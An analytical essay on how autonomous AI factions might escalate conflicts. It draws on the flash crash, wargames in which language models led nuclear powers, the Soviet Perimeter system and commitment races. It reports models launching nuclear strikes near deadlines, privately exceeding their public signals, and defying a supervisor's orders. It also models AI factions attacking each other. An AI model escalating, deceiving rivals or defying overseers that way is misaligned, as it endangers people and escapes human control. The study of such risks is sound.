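The best-documented example of automated programs driving each other comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's sequence of events at length and analyses trading records from the E-mini market, where the crash began. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

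The main events, in New York time, were:

- **2:32 p.m.** Prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. A mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- **2:32 to 2:45 p.m.** The program sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, initially absorbed some of them, along with other buyers.
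- **2:45:28 p.m.** Buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumed. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise.
- **3:08 p.m.** The contracts were back to almost their earlier price, and most individual shares had recovered.

PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* says the index fell about 3% in four minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of American shares, fell to a low about 9% below its opening level, with most of the fall coming within minutes.

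#### How the selling fed on itself

The fund's program had instructions to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, volume rose, and the program sold faster. Suppose each contract it sold led to 12 contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would then sell 1.08 contracts for each one it had sold before, and its selling would grow. If each sale led to only 11 contracts of trading, it would sell 0.99, and its selling would slowly shrink. The program also reacted to the previous minute's volume in a market where others traded many times a second.

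The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. They kept buying for a while as prices fell, but they and the other short-term traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash, but that their responses had made prices more volatile. A faction could likewise pass every test of its normal behaviour and still help to drive a conflict out of control.

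The fall also spread to individual shares, partly through stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

#### What the five-second pause did

The exchange's software triggered the pause when it detected that a chain of stop orders would push the price too far. During those five seconds, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price.

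The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) attributes the pause's success to the time it gave buyers' programs to send orders. The timing supports this explanation, and individual shares without such a pause kept falling after 2:45. But this was a single event, and the shares differed from the futures in other ways, so the comparison is not a clean test.

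The committee doubted that a five-second pause would have been enough if bad news had caused the fall. Many firms' programs had shut down until senior staff could review and restart them, which takes longer than five seconds. The exchange could pause trading repeatedly, but the committee warned that only algorithms could respond between pauses. It also worried that the long market-wide halts then in force might add to uncertainty.

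When data arrived late, uncertainty led some trading programs to withdraw from the market and others to sell their holdings. The withdrawals made the fall in prices worse because they left fewer buyers. In a conflict between A and B, withdrawing would usually ease the fighting, since a faction that stops attacking gives its rival less to respond to.

### Evidence from AI agents

There is much less evidence of cascades between AI agents. Attacks became more severe in Anthropic's experiment with rival coding agents, but this kind of severity has no unit, so the experiment doesn't provide a value for *k*.

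Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops as a risk when AI systems adapt to one another. They add that errors tolerable in one agent could compound in a network of agents, citing Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis of the flash crash among other studies. Hammond and colleagues classify risks but do not measure such a cascade. They also note that developers test today's AI systems in isolation, which helps explain why there are so few measurements.

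### Is a "flash war" a good analogy?

Some writers use the crash to warn of a "flash war", in which military AI systems provoke each other into a conflict that nobody chose. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that if programs could behave so unexpectedly in a tightly regulated market, a battlefield would be even less predictable. Both sides might also end up worse off if each system chose attacks that improved its own chance of winning.

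The market analogy helps explain how sensible individual responses can add up to a disaster. It is less useful for predicting how the disaster would end, because markets have at least three protections that A and B would lack.

A financial exchange can stop all its traders at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that combat has no such central control, and proposes that states agree by treaty to build automatic pauses into their systems. States can draw on existing treaties and international organisations, but an AI faction answers to no one, so it would pause only if it had chosen to or if a stronger third party forced it to. Russia had enough influence to calm the 2018 confrontation, but a third faction would have to act within seconds.

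Exchanges can also undo much of the damage. They later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades from the flash crash, according to PLANSPONSOR. A could restart machines that B had switched off, or restore lost data from a backup, but it could not undo an explosion or quickly replace a burnt-out transformer. Even reversible damage would matter if B finished its attack before A recovered.

Falling prices attract buyers, who push prices back towards their earlier level. A conflict may not have a similar stabilizing force. A weakened faction might be less threatening, but it would also be easier to destroy.

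#### What physical limits can prevent

A reasonable reply is that attacks, unlike orders to sell, run out, because each one needs a weapon or a way into the enemy's systems. Many attacks also take time. If every response needed a new break-in that took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, 38 responses would take about 24 days. That would leave plenty of time for A and B to talk, or for someone else to step in.

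This protection is much weaker if the factions have prepared their attacks in advance. Suppose A and B together have 1,000 openings into each other's systems, the first response uses one, and *k* is 1.2. At ten responses a second, the openings would run out in about three seconds. The shortage would limit the total damage, but it would stop the conflict only once nearly all the openings had been used.

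Damage also limits how strongly a faction can respond. If B destroys half of A's means of attack, A may be able to respond only half as strongly, which would cut its *k* from 1.2 to 0.6. But this also lowers the strike threshold for a faction that could disarm its rival with one large first strike.

The escalation through 38 small steps also depends on neither faction looking ahead. A faction that expected the exchange to keep growing might launch an all-out attack immediately. If both sides' weapons could survive such an attack, the faction would gain little by launching it and might do better not to respond to the latest provocation.

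## How AI models behave in simulated crises with deadlines

Formulas for escalation require assumptions about how strongly each side responds and whether it looks ahead. Researchers can observe these choices by having AI language models play the leaders of rival states, though the stakes are invented.

### Payne's crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had AI models lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. In nine open-ended games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. In both kinds of game, a side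 won immediately if its lead in territory became large enough.

Every turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its own abilities and its rival.
2. It forecast the rival's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match.
4. The game revealed both actions at once, and the side that had escalated further generally gained territory.

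The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a value, which the models did not see.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a test explosion and threats |
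| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one on a military target to several at once |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities and a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The values rank the actions roughly and do not measure harm. For example, an action at 850 only threatens cities, while one at 725 sets off several nuclear weapons.

### What changed under a deadline

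The table leaves out wins and losses in games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

With deadlines, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

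Deadlines changed the behaviour of one of the three models, GPT-5.2. Claude's own play hardly changed, but its win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with deadlines, largely because GPT-5.2 played differently. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with deadlines.

Models sometimes reduced their violence when they were losing, but none chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest choice they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7% of the time.

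Payne's rules explain some of this. A side that escalated less than its rival usually lost territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A and B, by contrast, do best in the payoff table when both hold. Payne's rules also made threats against cities count for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one.

### Forecasts and accidents

Overall, the models predicted each other's behavior fairly well. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some of the worst errors came near deadlines.

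On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning outright. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would set off a test explosion (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities (850) and won. In another game, one turn before the deadline, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes (725).

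Both forecasts relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved when it still had time to recover. Claude had considered the right explanation, writing that "desperation may override those constraints", but still forecast too mild an action. A could likewise learn little from B's long record of restraint about what B would do once B expected to lose for good. Even a faction with time to consider every possibility can give too little weight to the right one.

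Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The game reported the replacement to that model but showed its rival only the resulting action. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that models consider telling their rivals, but no model ever explained that an escalation was unintended, and the rivals treated accidents as deliberate.

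Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute others' actions to their character rather than their circumstances. But suspicion was often reasonable. Claude went beyond its public signal in 60% of its actions above 500. Accidents should affect at most 15% of such actions, so they could explain at most about a quarter of these surprises. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals in only about 10% of its actions, so a surprise from GPT-5.2 was much more likely to be an accident. An unexpected attack is therefore stronger evidence of hostile intent from some rivals than from others.

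### How much the deadline explains

The samples are very small. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time, and the same is true of Claude's. The two results overlap because three of GPT-5.2's wins were Claude's losses. GPT-5.2 also played Claude, the strongest player overall, in three of its four open-ended games, but played Gemini in five of its eight deadline games.

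GPT-5.2 played each deadline scenario only twice, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times. On questions about nuclear escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games concerned a state's credibility with its allies or the rise of a new power. In one deadline scenario, each side read that its rival was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the text described an enemy that wanted to overthrow the government and included the words "all options must be considered". Such wording can affect models' choices even without a deadline. When Jensen and colleagues added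 sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often.

Earlier rounds with no enforced deadline support Payne's interpretation. GPT-5.2 remained restrained in those rounds even when told in the scenario that survival required striking first. But Payne describes them only briefly and does not say how many there were.

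The timing of the attacks is mixed evidence. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early, and one of GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars came on turn 5 of 15. GPT-5.2 may have been looking ahead to the deadline or responding to the story's warning of an imminent attack.

Both of these wars also resulted from the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the game raised both to 1000. The LessWrong essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the rule could only make an action more severe, and that both games ended before GPT-5.2 could tell its rival what had happened. Using the values GPT-5.2 chose in those two games lowers its median peak under deadlines from 900 to roughly 790, which is still far higher than in open-ended games. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on turn 4 of a game about an expected first strike.

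### Where the escalation comes from

Earlier models also escalated in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. AI agents ran eight nations through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The crisis began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no particular incident. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use.

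The most escalatory model was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models by rewarding answers people prefer. This is consistent with Payne's suggestion that such training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat was near. But a single model without this training is weak evidence, and Payne could not inspect how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2.

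Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point instead to the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the games themselves cause the escalation. In their own wargame, AI players leading two nuclear powers settled a border crisis without war, and did so again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so the lack of such an instruction may not be the only reason their first results were calmer than his.

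If the instruction was the cause, it matters for A and B, because AI factions by definition pursue goals. A faction whose goal is to keep running has more reason to settle than one that must win a particular dispute. The rules of a game also limit how it can end. In simulations described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, AI models most often reached stalemates, pauses or bargains, whereas each of Payne's games had a winner.

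Payne's study also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and by Payne's summary the models were significantly more aggressive. People might still have gambled as GPT-5.2 did under Payne's deadlines, since his rules gave a losing side little reason to hold back.

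### A last turn is not a shortage of thinking time

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but not how long a model could think on each one. On the last turn, each model went through the same assessment, forecast and choice as on the first, but it had no later turns in which to recover.

A side that is behind with ten turns left before the deadline can hold and try to catch up. On the last turn, it will lose if it holds, even if its rival is not attacking. A mistaken strike then makes its position no worse, so *L*, the loss from such a strike, can fall to zero. When it does, the strike threshold also falls to zero, however long the side has to think.

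Having too little time to think does not change the stakes, but it favours holding back when a mistaken strike would do more harm than a justified one would prevent. A short thinking budget can therefore push a faction to hold back while a final deadline pushes it to strike.

Payne's results are evidence about a faction that has plenty of time to think but expects to lose permanently, as B might if A's lead kept growing. They provide little evidence for or against the hasty-attack hypothesis, which concerns a faction with too little time to interpret a warning.

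#### A final round in several languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put nine models in the known last round of a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent without nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt told the models to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

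GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every language, including when it was well ahead and would have won without launching. Unlike in Payne's games, it launched even when it was not facing defeat. This difference may be due to the impossibility of retaliation, the board-game framing, or both.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese, although the rules, the stakes and the last round were the same. If translating a prompt can change a model's behavior this much, the differences between Payne's stories could change it too.

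Touchent also told Sonnet to write out all its analysis in a particular language. In English, this raised launches from 40% to 93% of runs, but with a Japanese prompt and Japanese analysis, Sonnet launched in only 7%. The English result is therefore weak evidence that more thinking leads to more attacks. Touchent kept the models that can reason at length on low effort throughout, so the experiment cannot show what a larger thinking budget would do.

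### Separating the two causes

An experiment could separate the effect of a final deadline from that of a short thinking budget by varying each independently while keeping the model, story and rules the same.

| | Long thinking budget | Short thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| **No known last turn** | Baseline | Effect of hurried thinking alone |
| **Known last turn** | Effect of the deadline alone | Both together |

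In the top row, the game would have a 1 in 15 chance of ending after each turn, so it would last 15 turns on average but have no fixed last turn. In the bottom row, it would always end on turn 15. To vary the thinking budget, researchers could let the model reason at length or stop it after a few hundred words. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varies reasoning budgets to study cognitive bias in language models, though not in crises.

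The games would also need ambiguous warnings, some real and some false. Without them, a rise in strikes could mean that the model was making more mistakes or catching more real attacks. The hasty-attack hypothesis predicts more mistaken strikes when the thinking budget is short, even with no known last turn. If Payne's effect comes from the deadline, strikes should increase near a known last turn even when the model has plenty of time to think.

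Researchers should compare the same turn numbers across conditions, because crises may become harsher as they go on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found that in 90 simulations, the models' tolerance for civilian harm, measured on a scale of simulated casualties, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

Merely telling a model to hurry might also affect its decisions. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias its judgment towards "worst-case interpretations". Another version of the experiment could test this by telling the model that time is short without reducing its thinking budget.

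The experiment would need about 100 false warnings in each of its four conditions, each in a separate game, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistaken strikes from 40% to 60%. That is roughly 400 games, compared with Payne's 21. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs of a single model would be enough for a similar experiment on goals and types of move. The results might not carry over to other models, and GPT-5.2 is much older than systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

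#### Existing evidence on speed and reasoning

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that did involve machine speed. Human players commanded autonomous military systems and changed how much autonomy the systems had to show resolve. RAND reports that the systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. This wargame is closer to the hasty-attack hypothesis than Payne's deadlines are, but it was only one exploratory game. The players were also people, so the escalation may have come from the gap between human and machine speed, which would not exist between A and B.

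There is also limited evidence that more reasoning does not by itself prevent disasters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. In the study's simulations, stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, some of which went against a supervisor's orders. This counts against the simplest version of the room-to-check hypothesis, in which a faction becomes safer just by thinking more. The study did not test whether A would make fewer mistakes if it used the extra thinking to check a warning.

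## Responses fixed before the crisis

A faction that expects to have no time to decide during an attack can plan its responses beforehand. If it thinks at 1,000 times human speed, a quiet month gives it the equivalent of about 83 years of human thinking to work out a response to every kind of attack it can imagine. Its software could then apply the right rule within milliseconds. But the rules cover only what the faction foresaw, so they might not include anything like Stanislav Petrov's reasoning in 1983, when he judged a warning of five missiles to be false partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

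Fixing a response in advance can also deter B from attacking. If B destroys A's data centre, retaliating may do A no good, so B may attack in the hope that A will hold back. B has less reason to hope for this if A has already handed the decision to a rule that A cannot change.

### Rules that act on warning or on damage

Faction A can adopt a rule to strike as soon as its sensors report an attack, which amounts to launch on warning with nobody to stop it. It can instead adopt a rule to strike only after confirming real damage. Suppose A's sensors falsely report an attack once a year, and once in 50 years a fire wrecks its data centre in a way that looks like sabotage. The warning rule would start a war by mistake about once a year, and the damage rule about once in 50 years.

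A could also require its backup site to have lost contact with the data centre. As with sensors that share an error, this second condition would add little protection, because a fire that wrecked the data centre would probably cut the link too.

A rule that triggers retaliation only after damage doesn't require a quick decision. A's software can spend an hour checking the evidence, provided that the software and enough weapons survive. A can still retaliate by mistake, because even if the damage is real, B may not have caused it, or may have caused it by accident, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face. If A cannot cancel the rule, it will carry out the threat even after discovering the error, but if A can cancel it, B can again hope that A will hold back.

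Suppose, for illustration, that B has a 10% chance of attacking during a crisis and that an attack costs A 100. An automatic rule would lower the chance to 2%, but carrying out the threat would cost A a further 10. Let *f* be the probability that the rule retaliates by mistake and starts a war that costs A 80. A's expected loss is then:

- 10% × 100 = 10 without the rule;
- 2% × 110 + 80*f* = 2.2 + 80*f* with it.

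The rule benefits A as long as *f* is below 9.75%. But if B installs the same rule, either faction could start a war by mistake. With *f* at 7% for each, a faction does better with the rule whether or not its rival has it. When both have it, though, each expects to lose about 13 instead of 10.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest real example of a rule that waits for damage is the Soviet retaliation system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, call it semi-autonomous. By their account and that of Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, it worked roughly as follows:

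1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on.
2. Sensors measured radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors found such signs, the system checked whether it still had a link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link worked and no further signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down and left the decision to the leaders.
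5. If the link was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Rockets carrying radio transmitters would then fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of these rockets on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile then flew from its silo towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first they looked like an ordinary test.

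Accounts conflict over whether a person had to approve the launch. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. He wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". In his account, missiles could fire without any action by their local crews.

The blog post *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009) cites the Russian nuclear expert Pavel Podvig, who says Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system in the mid-1980s but rejected it. He says Perimeter was a different system that left the launch decision to people.

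Former Soviet officials contradicted one another too. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a Soviet rocket research institute, said the military had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. Later accounts mostly support the view that a human would make the launch decision, and by 2007 Blair himself was calling the system semi-automatic.

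Perimeter's present state is also unclear. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, who said in 2018 that the system was working and had been improved. However, a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, had earlier written that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. Yesin also said that Perimeter could launch only the missiles that survived the enemy's first strike, so an automatic rule does not by itself guarantee that a faction can retaliate.

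A could copy the most cautious part of the design, which takes the decision away from the leaders only when they can no longer make it. A small program at a remote site could stay inactive as long as A's main system kept answering. With that backup in place, A would have less need to act on a doubtful warning, just as Perimeter was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders. The backup would still be most dangerous in a crisis. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when officials would switch the system on.

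Perimeter also shows that a rule can ensure retaliation without deterring anyone. According to Timoshenko, the United States learned of the system only in 1993, from one of its developers. If so, Perimeter cannot have influenced American decisions during the Cold War.

### Whether automatic threats are more convincing

Schwartz and Horowitz studied what happens when a state announces such a system and uses it to threaten others. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone had programmed it to take the consequences into account. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected automatic threats to be more credible and effective than threats that a leader would have to carry out.

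They tested this in survey experiments set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

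The table shows how answers about the automatic threat differed from answers about the threat that Putin controlled.

| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
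| 117 British members of parliament (MPs), October 2024 | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | About 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

In their first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz explicitly told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later two surveys because a real system might let someone override the computer. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, while the MPs read both in random order, so the samples are not strictly comparable.

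The MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automatic, even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought that an automatic system would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation.

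Automation also mattered less to the MPs than whether the threat was explicit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' willingness to back down by 0.39 points over the vague warning, and automating the threat added another 0.18.

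#### The argument from the results, and objections to it

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that these effects could tempt some states to automate nuclear launches. The most likely to do so are states that fear a strike on their leadership, expect a very fast conventional defeat, or are already losing a war. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating launches, and warn that the system could malfunction or that a third party could hack it to start a war between its enemies. The effects they measured are modest, and many people did not change their minds.

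Bluffing is another problem. If an automatic system frightens rivals, a state can gain by falsely claiming to have one. It is unlikely to prove its claim by publishing the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The experiments avoided this problem because participants were told that the system was real and switched on.

But A's announcement may deter B even if B doubts it. Suppose B would gain 10 from attacking A and lose 50 if A retaliated, so B holds back if it thinks retaliation is more than 20% likely. If A would retaliate 10% of the time without the rule and always with it, B is deterred once it gives the announcement more than about an 11% chance of being true. A bluff therefore needs little credibility to work, and B may have to take seriously a rule that does not exist.

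AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a different objection, that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats. That may be good advice for governments, which can keep people in charge of their weapons, but it does not help with fully autonomous AI factions.

Another reason the experiments are weak evidence about A and B is that they compared a machine with a human leader, whereas B would be comparing a fixed rule with an AI system that can reconsider. The theory still applies, since that system might decide that retaliation was pointless. But nobody has measured how much more a fixed rule would influence an AI opponent, which has no voters to answer to and might understand the rule far better than an MP would.

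### The commitment race

If a fixed response gives A an advantage, B will want one too. Daniel Kokotajlo describes where this could lead in *The Commitment Races problem*. The argument has five steps:

1. Some agents choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. They give in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, even if the threat was unfair.
2. Such an agent gains by binding itself to a demand before its rival does, because the rival will then adapt to the demand.
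3. Each side can see this, so each wants to bind itself before it learns of a commitment by the other.
4. Binding itself sooner means binding itself with less knowledge and less thought.
5. Two sides that bind themselves in ignorance of each other may choose demands that cannot both be met, and then neither can back down.

The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

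Suppose A and B both want the output of a power station. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to demanding most of it.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A binds itself** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both factions stay flexible, they share the power equally. If only A binds itself, B learns of this and settles for what is left. If both bind themselves, they fight and wreck the station.

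Let *c* be the probability that B binds itself. Without knowing what B has done, A can expect 8(1 − *c*) from binding itself and 5(1 − *c*) + 2*c* from staying flexible, so binding itself is better for A whenever *c* is below 60%. If both sides reason this way, in equilibrium each binds itself 60% of the time. They then fight in 36% of disputes and get 3.2 each on average, although they would each get 5 if both stayed flexible.

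In this model, fights are rarer when they would do more damage. If each side stood to lose 50 in a fight, each would bind itself only about 5% of the time, and they would fight in 0.3% of disputes. So the simple game does not by itself predict a catastrophe between careful players. The danger in Kokotajlo's argument comes mostly from the fourth step, in which the players stop being careful.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AGIs that each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair division. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

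The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, of which A could use all and B at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have used, which is 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to the second definition and B to the first, A will demand 67 hours and B will demand 50, for a total of 117, and each will regard the other's demand as bullying.

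#### What "first" means

Kokotajlo stresses that committing "first" does not refer to clock time. A's commitment influences B only if B learns of it before making its own choice. Suppose A binds itself and immediately tells B, 10,000 km away, and the message takes 0.05 seconds to arrive. If B binds itself 0.04 seconds after A does, A's commitment came earlier but could not have influenced B's choice.

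Faster thinking can make such a collision more likely. A person could not have decided anything in those 0.05 seconds, but at 1,000 times human speed, B has the equivalent of 50 seconds to bind itself without knowing what A has done.

Thinking faster can also put a faction at a disadvantage. Suppose A thinks so quickly that it predicts B's demand before B makes it. If A cares only about consequences, it will adapt to that demand, and B will get the larger share despite acting later. If A had been slower or less interested in predicting B, it might have committed to its own demand first and won the larger share. A faster faction can use its speed to think longer before choosing, but in a race to commit first, it gains an advantage by not doing so.

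### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that agents are under pressure to commit early, possibly before they are capable enough to foresee this trap and choose a more sensible commitment. As a group, they would gain by waiting and learning more, but each gains individually by committing sooner. This is a reply to the objection that any system able to run its own weapons would foresee the trap, and it is stronger for young systems than for mature ones. A faction that had spent the equivalent of decades on the problem could hardly overlook the trap, unless an earlier, less capable version had already bound it.

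Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AGIs may not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AGI could bind itself to a threat by changing its own code, which people cannot do, and might find it easier to convince others that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. These are reasons to expect AGIs to behave differently from people, but there is no evidence yet of how differently, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

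#### Committing without looking

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents do not need to hurry. It proposes that each side avoid learning what the other has committed to, think for as long as it likes, commit itself, and only then look at the other's commitment. A rival gains nothing by making an extreme demand first, because the other side does not know about the demand when it chooses its own commitment.

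Two sides that choose blindly may still ask for too much, so the proposal replaces all-out war with limited punishment. Each side commits to demanding a share of a pie. It destroys whatever the other side takes beyond the remainder, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. The second penalty discourages a side from demanding 70% in the hope that its rival will ask for only 30%.

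If both sides demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. In general, when both demand the same share *s*, each gets 200 − 3*s* per cent, so each point above 50 reduces both shares by three points. At 55% they keep 35% each, and at two thirds they keep nothing. In the dispute over 100 hours of computing, the same rule would leave A with 33 hours and B with 17, so they would lose half the time but avoid a war.

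Within days, the author found what they called a possibly fatal flaw in the essay. A side could improve its own rule by adding an exception under which it gives in to any rival that bound itself to an extreme demand before knowing about the exception. This avoids a costly fight without encouraging extreme demands, because the exception excludes rivals who knew of it. But if enough sides add the exception, blindly binding oneself to an extreme demand becomes a winning strategy again, and the race may return. The author still thinks limited punishment could keep a small clash from becoming a disaster.

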